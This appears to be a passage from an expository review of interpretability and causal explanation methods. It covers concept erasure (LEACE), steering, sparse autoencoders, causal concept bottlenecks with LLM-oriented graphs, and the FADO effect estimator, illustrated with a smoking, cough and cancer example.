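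Researchers must also choose the control concepts. For coughing, smoking would be an obvious choice, but a model that retains information about smoking also retains some information about coughing, since smokers cough more often than non-smokers.

### Linear erasure in two dimensions

Other methods erase a concept without any retraining. *LEACE* (2023), by researchers at EleutherAI and several other institutions, starts from a theorem about linear classifiers. If the average activations are the same with and without a concept, and only then, no linear classifier can detect the concept better than by giving every input the same answer. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It stretches the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the direction between the two averages, and then reverses the stretching.

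Consider again the layer with one activation for smoking and one for coughing, in the model that uses only smoking. The model predicts 1% for non-smokers and 9 points more for smokers. If we plot each person as a point, the average is (0.638, 1) for people who cough and (0.212, 0) for everyone else. To erase coughing, LEACE slides every point parallel to the line between these averages until the coughing activation is 0.207, the population average:

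new smoking activation = smoking − 0.426 × (cough − 0.207)

| Group | Smoking activation before | After | Prediction before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers who cough | 1 | 0.66 | 10% | 7.0% |
| Smokers who don't cough | 1 | 1.09 | 10% | 10.8% |
| Non-smokers who cough | 0 | −0.34 | 1% | −2.0% |
| Non-smokers who don't cough | 0 | 0.09 | 1% | 1.8% |

The model does not use coughing, but erasing coughing from its internal values changes every prediction and produces a negative probability. The erasure also removes the average difference in predicted risk between people who cough and people who don't, so a researcher who attributed the change to coughing would get the same false score, 3.8 points, that comparing averages gives.

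This happens because people who cough are more likely to smoke, so the line between the averages leans towards smoking. Some older methods also slide the points parallel to this line, but onto a second line at right angles to it. This makes the averages equal too, but moves the points further (a mean squared distance of 0.222 instead of 0.194).

### Overlapping directions

In this example, the network itself keeps smoking and coughing apart, and only the data mix them. A network can also represent two concepts by directions that overlap. Suppose the directions for smoking (s) and coughing (c) both have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. Half of s then lies along c, since cos 60° = 0.5. Erasing c leaves:

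s − 0.5c, with length √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87

After cough is erased, the smoking vector keeps 87% of its length, but the model's response to smoking may fall by more than 13%. What remains of the vector points in a slightly different direction, so the activation along s is only 0.75 units. If the model adds 9 percentage points for each unit along s, its prediction for a smoker without a cough falls from 10% to 7.75%, even though this person had no cough to erase.

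The model originally predicts 14.5% for a smoker who coughs, because her cough adds half a unit along s. Removing only the cough would lower the prediction by 4.5 points. Erasing the cough direction lowers it by 6.75 points, so an explanation based on erasure would overstate the effect of coughing by 2.25 points. If the smoking and cough directions were 30 degrees apart, erasing the cough direction would leave the smoking vector with only half its length and a quarter of its effect on the prediction.

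### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured this kind of damage on 19,237 chest x-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They were concerned with privacy, since a hospital might want to share activations that help others detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) without revealing which patients had a chest tube. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

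A linear classifier ranked an image with pneumothorax above one without it 90.7% of the time. After the researchers used LEACE to erase information about chest tubes and retrained the classifier, this fell to 73.1%. The classifier probably did use tubes to some extent, but the erasure also removed signs of pneumothorax itself, so the size of the drop doesn't show how heavily the classifier depended on tubes.

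He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear classifiers. For example, a score that is 1 for every patient with pneumothorax and 0 for everyone else averages 0.88 among patients with a tube and 0.11 among the others, even though it contains no separate information about tubes. LEACE has to make these averages equal, so the score must either lose its information about pneumothorax or be distorted by tubes. On the x-rays, pneumothorax did become harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without.

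They solve this by removing the differences between patients with and without a tube separately for each diagnosis. This raised the classifier's result to 86.5%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. In the smoking model, erasing coughing separately among smokers and non-smokers would leave the smoking activation unchanged and correctly give coughing an effect of zero, but this requires a record of who smokes.

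### Reading a concept and using it

A model may not use a concept even if a classifier can read it perfectly from one of the model's layers. In the two-activation layer, a classifier could identify who coughs without error, although coughing never affects the prediction. Joshi and colleagues also cite experiments in which classifiers learned randomly assigned labels from a model's activations, so high accuracy can partly reflect memorisation.

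In early work on this question, Elazar and colleagues (2021) introduced an erasure method called "amnesic probing". They removed a property such as part of speech from BERT's activations and checked whether BERT still predicted hidden words. They found no correlation between how easily a classifier could read a property from the activations and how much removing it affected BERT's predictions.

The original experiment used INLP, which is far from precise. When *LEACE* repeated it, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left traces of part of speech, whereas LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The layer where removal had the largest effect on BERT also differed, with layer 6 for INLP and layer 11 for LEACE, although classifiers read part of speech best in earlier layers. INLP's effect is hard to attribute to part of speech because the method removed so many dimensions.

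Joshi and colleagues describe the original effect of erasing part of speech from BERT as minimal, but this does not mean that language models ignore part of speech. *LEACE* later reported erasing it from every layer of several larger models. In the smallest LLaMA model, this raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions made no difference. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, so the choice of method can account for much of the apparent effect.

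Finding no effect is not conclusive either. LEACE hides a concept only from linear classifiers, and the later layers of a network are not linear, so a model could still use a concept that a researcher believes is gone. After He and colleagues erased the concept of a chest tube, a more flexible classifier still ranked patients with a tube above patients with the same diagnosis and no tube 77% of the time. These problems may help explain why erasure had the largest error of the methods that Toker and colleagues compared on their medical data.

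### Adding a direction

Researchers can also strengthen a concept by adding its direction to the activations, which they call steering:

new activations = activations + α × v

Here v is the direction and α is the strength. For sentiment, v could be the difference between the average activations for positive and negative reviews. If the model's text becomes more positive as α grows, v gives some control over sentiment.

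Steering can also remove a direction from the activations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is a special case of LEACE in which the activations average zero and vary equally in every direction. Removing a direction can therefore give a concept false credit, as LEACE can.

Joshi and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence of control, but not as evidence that the model has a separate internal variable for the concept. The steering direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and the change may work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

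### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being told which concepts to find. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Its training minimises:

(error in rebuilding the activations) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

A researcher can then switch one feature off, rebuild the activations and see how the model's output changes. Usually, a person or a language model describes what the feature means after looking at the texts in which it is active. Joshi and colleagues point out that these descriptions can score well even for networks with random weights.

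The penalty on feature strengths can favour merging concepts that often occur together. Suppose the model represents smoking and coughing as directions of length 1 at right angles. With a separate feature for each, a smoker who coughs needs a total strength of 2. A single feature for "smoker with a cough", also of length 1, would need a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. In the invented population, adding this third feature would lower the average penalty from 0.51 to 0.43 and still rebuild everyone's activations perfectly. But switching off the "cough" feature would then have no effect on smokers who cough, because the merged feature would represent their cough.

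Joshi and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that sparse autoencoders trained on language models merge correlated features, a problem the researchers call "feature hedging". A low training error doesn't rule this out, since many different sets of features can result in a similar error.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's three levels to decide which claims such experiments can support. The table applies their distinctions to a model that reads film reviews.

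| Evidence | Example | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A classifier reads sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy | Layer 12 contains information about sentiment | The model uses this information |
| Intervention | Changing layer 12 makes the output more positive | This change affects the output on reviews like those tested | Only layer 12 controls sentiment, or the change works on all texts |
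| Counterfactual | For one review, a causal model shows what the output would have been after a different activation | The different activation would have changed this output | The same is true of other reviews |

A counterfactual claim requires a structural causal model that specifies what stays fixed. Because a network is a computer program, anyone can rerun it with one number changed and everything else the same, but this shows only the effect of changing that number. A claim about the effect of a review's sentiment also requires knowing which other activations would have been different if the review had been negative.

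In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used language models to classify 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models. In 53.5% of them, the wording could suggest more than the method supported. The share falls to 47% without cases that rest only on conventional phrases, such as calling a set of components "the circuit". These figures are rough because different language models agreed only moderately on the classifications.

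Even an intervention can't separate two concepts that always vary together in the data. Suppose every positive review is about a comedy and every negative review is about a horror film. Any split of the weight between sentiment and topic then fits the reviews equally well, so a direction found from them could represent either concept or any mixture of the two. Adding that direction to the model's activations may change the output, but this doesn't show which of these it represents.

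Positive reviews of horror films would help, but more reviews of the same kind wouldn't. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. They also describe a type of sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts and provably recovers separate concepts if the differences between the texts are varied enough. This guarantee doesn't apply to sentiment or topic alone if the two always change together in the pairs.

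### The case for methods that simply work

Some researchers think such guarantees are unnecessary. Classifiers trained on activations predict sentiment accurately, steering changes behaviour, and concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve. On this pragmatic view, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and colleagues (2025), researchers should test a method on tasks that reflect their ultimate goal and judge it by the results.

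Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. They cite classifiers that fail on new kinds of data and steering directions that become unreliable outside the texts used to develop them. A direction that mixes sentiment and topic would sort the comedy and horror reviews perfectly, but it could misclassify a positive review of a horror film.

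The pragmatic view is reasonable for a website that only needs to sort more reviews of the same kind, because it doesn't matter whether the direction represents sentiment or topic. It is harder to defend for an explanation that attributes a prediction to "sentiment". Joshi and colleagues argue that knowing which concepts varied separately in the data would help researchers predict such failures, but they acknowledge this still needs testing on failures nobody has seen yet.

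## Explanations built on causal graphs and estimated effects

Editing an input or an activation can show what a prediction depends on. But experiments on the model alone can't show whether the prediction would still track the outcome after a treatment, because that depends on causes in the world. Some researchers therefore arrange a model's concepts in a causal graph, so that each concept's value follows from its causes. Others estimate how much each feature affects the outcome without using the model.

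### A bottleneck arranged by cause and effect

De Felice and colleagues build their alternative to the ordinary concept bottleneck model in four steps:

1. Choose the concepts. Experts can list them. If there are no experts, a language model proposes concepts, and a second model that matches pictures with words labels the training examples.
2. Learn a partial graph from the records. The algorithm starts with no connections, adds those that most improve a score for how well the graph fits, and then removes any that lower the score. Where the data can't settle a direction, it leaves a line without an arrowhead.
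3. Settle the open lines. For each one, the language model GPT-4o must decide whether changing the first concept changes the second, whether the reverse is true, or whether neither affects the other. It also receives the most relevant passages from a document search. The researchers ask ten times, and the most frequent answer orients the line or deletes it.
4. Predict along the arrows. A neural network turns the input into a separate list of numbers, an embedding, for each variable. A variable with no causes in the graph comes straight from its embedding. Every other variable is a weighted sum of its parents, the variables with arrows into it.

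The weights in the last step are not fixed. A small network sets them anew for each input x, using the embedding of the variable to be predicted:

variable i = Σ wᵢⱼ(x) × (parent j), summed over the parents of variable i

### Accuracy and wrong arrows

De Felice and colleagues tested the model on simulated records from five published causal networks, so they could compare the learned graph with the true one. The smallest network, Asia, has eight variables about lung disease. The model predicted breathlessness with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for an ordinary bottleneck and 71.0% for a network without concepts. On real chest x-rays, it detected a collapsed lung with 80.5% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary bottleneck and 80.1% for a concept embedding model, which has no causal graph.

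The number of wrong arrows differed much more. The count includes missing arrows and arrows that point the wrong way.

| Network | True arrows | Wrong in an ordinary bottleneck | Wrong after learning from data | Wrong after the language model's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (proteins in cells) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance (car insurance) | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
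| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (hail forecasts) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The ordinary bottleneck is a weak baseline because nobody designed its arrows to describe the world. In the Asia network, it has an arrow from each of the seven other variables to breathlessness. Two of these are right, five are wrong, and six true arrows are missing. In four of the five networks, most of the improvement came from the data, and the language model corrected at most three arrows.

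Sachs is the exception. De Felice and colleagues also report a weighted distance between the graphs, in which a missing arrowhead adds 1/5, a missing arrow 1/4, a reversed arrow 1/3 and an invented arrow 1. After the data step, the distance for Sachs was 3.4, or 17 × 1/5, so the algorithm had found all 17 connections but none of their directions. The final distance of 1.83 implies that the language model oriented ten connections correctly, deleted six real ones and reversed one.

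These penalties don't suit a reader who wants to know what to change. Reversing the arrow from cancer to coughing would produce the mistake the model is meant to prevent, but it would be penalized only a third as much as inventing an arrow.

### What the language model knows

For Sachs, the document search reduced the number of wrong arrows from 12 to 7. But the researchers supplied these documents themselves because some sources were not accessible online, and their example of such a source is the paper that published the network. If GPT-4o read that paper, the test shows that it can extract a known graph from a text, which is useful but doesn't help when nobody has published the graph.

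Asking the language model about every pair of variables, without any data, worked badly. On Asia it got 13 arrows wrong, or 12 with retrieved passages, more than the ordinary bottleneck did. This may be partly because the question doesn't distinguish direct causes from indirect ones. Smoking affects breathlessness only through disease, for example, so the true graph has no arrow between the two. Of Asia's 28 pairs of variables, 8 are direct causes and effects and 10 are indirect ones, so a language model that answered every question correctly would add ten wrong arrows.

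Good results on Asia may also come from memory. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4 only the network's name and its list of variables, and it reproduced every arrow. A method that builds graphs with a language model alone had an F1 score (1 for a perfect graph) of 0.93 on Asia, but 0.54 on a graph of Alzheimer's disease published after the language model's training data ended. Using the language model's graph as a starting point for an algorithm that learns from data raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67.

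Memory may not explain the whole gap, because the Alzheimer's graph is also harder. Five experts drew it, often disagreed, and kept every arrow that at least two supported.

Other tests suggest that memorisation varies by network. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), the small language model gpt-5-nano reproduced the Asia network almost perfectly but showed little or no sign of having memorised four others. *DMCD* (2026), which describes another method that combines a language model with data, reports no evidence that memorised graphs explain its results. One of its checks asked the language model to complete sentences from the papers behind the test networks. This check provides only weak evidence against memorisation, since a language model could have memorised a graph without memorising any particular sentence about it.

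### Where the symptoms go

Doctors diagnose diseases largely from their effects, such as coughs and shadows on x-rays. But a model that predicts each variable from its causes doesn't use these effects to predict the disease. De Felice and colleagues keep only the concepts that directly or indirectly cause the outcome in the graph.

This hardly matters on Asia, because breathlessness is a symptom. Six of the seven other variables are among its causes, and only the x-ray finding drops out. If the task were to predict lung cancer, smoking would be the only concept left. Smoking is also the only concept left for the invented population in the cough example. The model needs information about the cough from another source to predict 18.2% for a smoker who coughs, instead of 10% for every smoker.

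The causal model can get this information from the embeddings, as one of the paper's experiments shows. The researchers removed every concept from Asia except smoking and breathlessness. The accuracy of an ordinary bottleneck with a linear second half fell to 56.0%, but the causal model still reached 70.8%, almost as high as a network with no concepts. About 15 percentage points of accuracy therefore came from information in the input that no named concept represented. De Felice and colleagues present this as a strength, because an incomplete list of concepts reduces accuracy only slightly. It also resembles leakage, except that the hidden information is in the weights instead of the concept values.

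A reader can see the weights but not the reasons for them. Suppose the cancer model represents concepts as log-odds, with +4 for someone who almost certainly smokes and −4 for someone who almost certainly doesn't. The published formula has no constant term, so these are the weights it needs to make the best predictions:

| Group | Value of "smoker" | Weight on "smoker" | Predicted cancer risk |
|---|---|---|---|
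| Smokers who cough | +4 | −0.38 | 18.2% |
| Smokers who don't cough | +4 | −0.82 | 3.6% |
| Non-smokers who cough | −4 | 0.63 | 7.5% |
| Non-smokers who don't cough | −4 | 1.52 | 0.2% |

Every prediction is right, but the negative weights make smoking look protective for smokers. If someone changes "smoker" to −4 for a smoker who coughs and leaves the weight on it unchanged, her predicted risk rises from 18.2% to 81.8%. Adding a constant term would make sensible weights possible, but training wouldn't guarantee them. If the input shows who smokes, the constant could produce the whole prediction and leave smoking with a weight of zero.

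A published explanation for one Asia patient has a similar problem. The model is 99% certain that the patient has lung cancer, but it predicts no breathlessness, mainly because of a strong negative weight on "lung cancer or tuberculosis". If this weight were a causal effect, lung disease would prevent breathlessness. More likely, the embedding contained evidence that this patient was not breathless, and the weight changed to fit that evidence.

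De Felice and colleagues prove that their model, whatever graph it uses, can match the predictions of any neural network. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the graph is right. On the insurance data, for example, the model was 66.4% accurate with either the true graph or the learned one, which had 18 wrong arrows.

With a correct graph, the explanation would no longer list "cough", so it would not lead a reader to treat coughs to prevent cancer. But the prediction would still depend on the cough. If a patient took cough medicine and her next input showed no cough, her weight would change and her predicted risk would fall from 18.2% to 3.6%. The third premise would fail as before, and the explanation would attribute the drop to smoking.

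A graph can also keep the symptoms and use them as evidence, which is how Bayesian networks such as Asia normally produce a diagnosis. Suppose a smoker's odds of cancer are 1 to 9. A cough is twice as common among smokers with cancer (80%) as among those without (40%), so it doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 18.2%. This explanation shows how much the cough raises the estimated risk and that the cough is a sign of cancer, not a cause. If medicine then suppresses the cough, its absence is no evidence against cancer, so the risk stays at 18.2%.

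### Coloured digits and a biased hiring manager

In a test of false correlations, the models classified handwritten digits as odd or even. In the training pictures, every odd digit was green and every even digit was red or blue. In the test pictures, the even digits were green. The data step linked colour to oddness, but the language model correctly removed the link, leaving the digit's value as the only cause.

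All the models, including the causal one, still failed on the new pictures. Deleting the arrow from colour does not stop the network from using colour to guess the number, so the explanation would cite the number while the number detector was responding to colour. The graph helped only when the researchers filled in the true number. The causal model's accuracy then rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model, because colour could no longer affect the answer separately from the number.

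The second test used photographs of celebrities and an invented hiring manager. An applicant counted as "qualified" if she was attractive or wore both heavy makeup and lipstick, and the manager hired qualified applicants with a pointy nose. The researchers fixed the value of "qualified" and measured how much "attractive" still affected the hiring prediction. The effect was 0.0% in the causal model and 11.8% to 21.9% in three models without a causal graph.

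That zero follows from the design, because attractiveness affects hiring only through "qualified" in the graph. Once "qualified" is fixed, changing "attractive" can't have any effect. But the network that sets the weights for the hiring decision still receives information from the photograph and could respond to attractiveness there. To rule this out, the researchers would have to edit the photographs.

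The causal model also needed fewer corrections than the others to improve its predictions, because correcting one concept updates all of its effects. The test suited this design, since the researchers corrected causes before effects and measured accuracy on the remaining variables. Doctors more often know the symptoms and want to infer the disease, but correcting a symptom can't improve the model's estimate of its cause, because the model passes values only from cause to effect.

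### Hidden causes and faulty knowledge

The algorithm that learns the graph assumes the records include all important common causes. If nobody had recorded smoking, the algorithm would connect stained fingers with cancer, and only the language model could remove the connection. De Felice and colleagues leave hidden confounders to future work. They also acknowledge that biased data or background documents can make the graph less reliable, that current algorithms don't handle large graphs well, and that the embeddings may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

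### Graphs of a finished model

Other researchers use causal graphs to explain an existing model's predictions. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to imitate the first one's scores. The second model is given a graph that connects the concepts with one another and with the score, and it learns the strength of each arrow. The graph can come from an expert or an algorithm. In the experiments, algorithms learned it from the concepts and the original model's scores, and no arrow could go from the score to a concept.

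Explaining the original model does not reduce its accuracy, because the model is left unchanged. In a warbler recognition task, the imitation's scores differed from the original's by an average of 5.7 percentage points with fixed arrow strengths, and 1.2 points when the strengths could vary between pictures. The smaller difference is less impressive than it looks, because that version receives the original score as an input.

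Moreira and colleagues also use the graph to calculate what the score would have been with or without a concept. They call the result a total effect, but they say they keep the other concepts fixed, which would give only the direct effect. In the cough example, the total and direct effects of smoking differed considerably.

Both kinds of effect describe how the model behaves. In an explanation of one online purchase, "suspicious device" contributed most to the fraud score. A fraudster who bought a new phone might get a lower score, but the purchase would still be fraudulent. A perfect graph of this kind for the cancer model would have an arrow from "cough" to the score, because the score does depend on coughing. Moreira and colleagues say that their method copies any bias in the original model, because they want to make such biases visible.

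Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, draw a graph of how a language model gets from a text to an answer. They do this in four phases:

1. The language model classifies a set of texts, for example as descriptions of migraine, sinusitis or influenza.
2. It proposes concepts that distinguish the classes and records, for each text, which diagnoses each concept supports.
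3. It rewrites each text in a chain of small edits, each aimed at one concept. The researchers keep an edit only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did.
4. An algorithm learns a graph from the edited texts, with the answer as the end point.

Three language models proposed much the same concepts for the medical texts that Toker and colleagues generated, and these concepts matched the symptoms in the original equations. But the learned graphs connected the symptoms differently for each language model.

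There is no true graph to compare these with, so the researchers checked whether a concept's parents in the graph predict it well. For Gemini 2 Flash, the parents of the diagnosis predicted 67% of its answers, against an average of 61% for other sets of concepts and 33% for guessing. This tests association, and the parents failed to predict a third of the answers. The same language model also chose the concepts, labelled them and judged the edits. Since each label states which diagnoses a concept supports, the model could have fitted its labels to an answer it had already reached.

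The arrows in these graphs mean different things.

| Method | End point of the graph | What an arrow between two concepts describes |
|---|---|---|
| De Felice and colleagues | The outcome | Cause and effect in the world |
| Moreira and colleagues | An existing model's score | A relation between the concepts in the records |
| Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues | A language model's answer | How its reading of one concept affects its reading of another |

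The arrow between the same two variables can point in opposite directions in different causal graphs. In the equations behind the medical texts, migraine causes headache. In a graph of a language model's reasoning, "headache" leads to the answer "migraine". Both arrows can be correct, but only the first helps someone who wants to prevent headaches.

A method with "causal" in its title may explain causes only within the model. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) add a layer of concepts to an existing network and train it so that the concepts present in an input are enough to produce the output. They state that every effect they measure is within the model. To keep absent concepts from having any influence, their training penalises any change in the output when an absent concept is switched on. This requirement would be strange for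 diagnosis, since a good model should raise a smoker's predicted risk when she develops a cough.

### Estimating effects from a table

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, set the predictive model aside and ask which features would change the outcome. They define a feature's effect as follows:

effect = (E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)]) / (standard deviation of Y)

Y is the outcome, and X is one feature, rescaled so that +1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below its average. Ordinary records don't contain the true effects, so the researchers trained a network, FADO, on simulated data. They drew random structural causal models from 11 families, generated a table of data from each, and calculated the true effects from the model's equations. Over 150,000 training steps, FADO learned to estimate these effects from the table alone. It can now estimate them for a new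 table of up to 15 features in about a second on a laptop.

The researchers compared FADO with SHAP, which divides a model's prediction among its features, on five small causal structures. The table shows average results over 50 versions of each structure.

| Structure | Feature | True effect | FADO | Plain correlation | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | X, a direct cause | 1.33 | 0.66 | 1.34 | 0.52 |
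| X ← Z → Y | X, which shares a recorded cause with Y | 0 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 0.07 |
| X → M → Y | X, an indirect cause | 1.08 | 0.56 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| X → M → Y | M, the step between | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| Y → X | X, an effect of the outcome | 0 | 0.00 | 1.36 | 0.52 |
| X → C ← Y | C, an effect of both X and Y | 0 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.53 |

SHAP gives the same score, 0.52, to a direct cause of the outcome, such as smoking, and to an effect of it, such as coughing. It gives the indirect cause a score near zero, as expected when the intermediate step is recorded. FADO identifies the causes correctly in all five structures but underestimates most of the effects by about half. Flaxman and colleagues recommend it for ranking features, not for measuring effects.

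On larger random linear systems, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, compared with 0.62 for a baseline that used each feature's correlation with the outcome. With hidden confounders, the gap was smaller, with correlations of 0.74 for FADO and 0.60 for the baseline. In a separate comparison on linear systems with five features, SHAP reached 0.51 and FADO 0.98. LiNGAM, an older algorithm designed for such systems, did slightly better than FADO, but it did much worse when relationships were not linear. Different versions of SHAP gave similar results.

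FADO can sometimes find the direction of an effect from the noise in the data. Suppose Y equals X plus noise that is independent of X. Fitting X as a function of Y, as if X were the effect, usually leaves noise that depends on Y. But if X and the original noise are both normally distributed, the two directions fit equally well, so the noise can't be used to tell them apart.

### Tests on real data

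All of these test systems came from the same families as the training data or closely resembled them. FADO did worse on data that was less similar. One test used a real marketing experiment, in which a company randomly chose which customers to e-mail and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added several misleading columns to the data, including a noisy copy of the visit record, which can't have caused the visits.

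| Column | Effect in the experiment or by design | FADO's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The e-mail | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| A stand-in correlated with the e-mail | 0 | 0.16 |
| A noisy copy of the outcome | 0 | 1.03 |

SHAP also ranked the copy of the outcome first. But FADO assigned a large effect to a consequence of the visits and none to the e-mail that caused some of them, so a marketing manager who relied on it would have made the mistake it is meant to prevent.

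A similar error occurred with a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which researchers can set each lamp separately. FADO estimated the largest effect, 0.92, for a passive sensor that does not influence the outcome, and only 0.66 for the blue light, whose true effect was 1.70. According to the paper's text, SHAP ranked this sensor highest, but the paper's table lists SHAP values of 0.14 for the sensor and 0.69 for the blue light.

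The results were better on 124 randomised trials without misleading columns, where FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured treatment effects. But those effects were the differences between the treated and untreated groups, which anyone can calculate without FADO.

### When the data can't settle the direction

If several causal models fit a table equally well, FADO returns roughly the average of their effects, weighted by how common each model was in its training. Flaxman and colleagues illustrate this with two normally distributed variables, X and Y, with a correlation of 0.6. The effect of X on Y is 1.2 if X causes Y and 0 if Y causes X. If both models were equally common in training, the best estimate is 0.6, which is wrong in either case but has a smaller worst-case error than an estimate of 0 or 1.2.

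A reader who sees only the number 0.6 can't tell whether it means a moderate effect or an even chance of a large effect or none. The researchers also estimate FADO's uncertainty by recomputing it on random resamples of the table. Leaving out the most uncertain features reduces the average error considerably, and the sensor in the light tunnel was one of the features with high uncertainty. But the intervals are far too narrow. In linear systems where the data can't determine the causal direction, the 95% intervals contained the true effect of a real cause only about 25% of the time.

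The cough example is another such case, because its table fits any causal order of smoking, coughing and cancer equally well. FADO's estimate for coughing would therefore depend on the worlds its developers chose for training. A trial that gave cough medicine to a random half of the people who cough could directly measure the medicine's effect on cancer.
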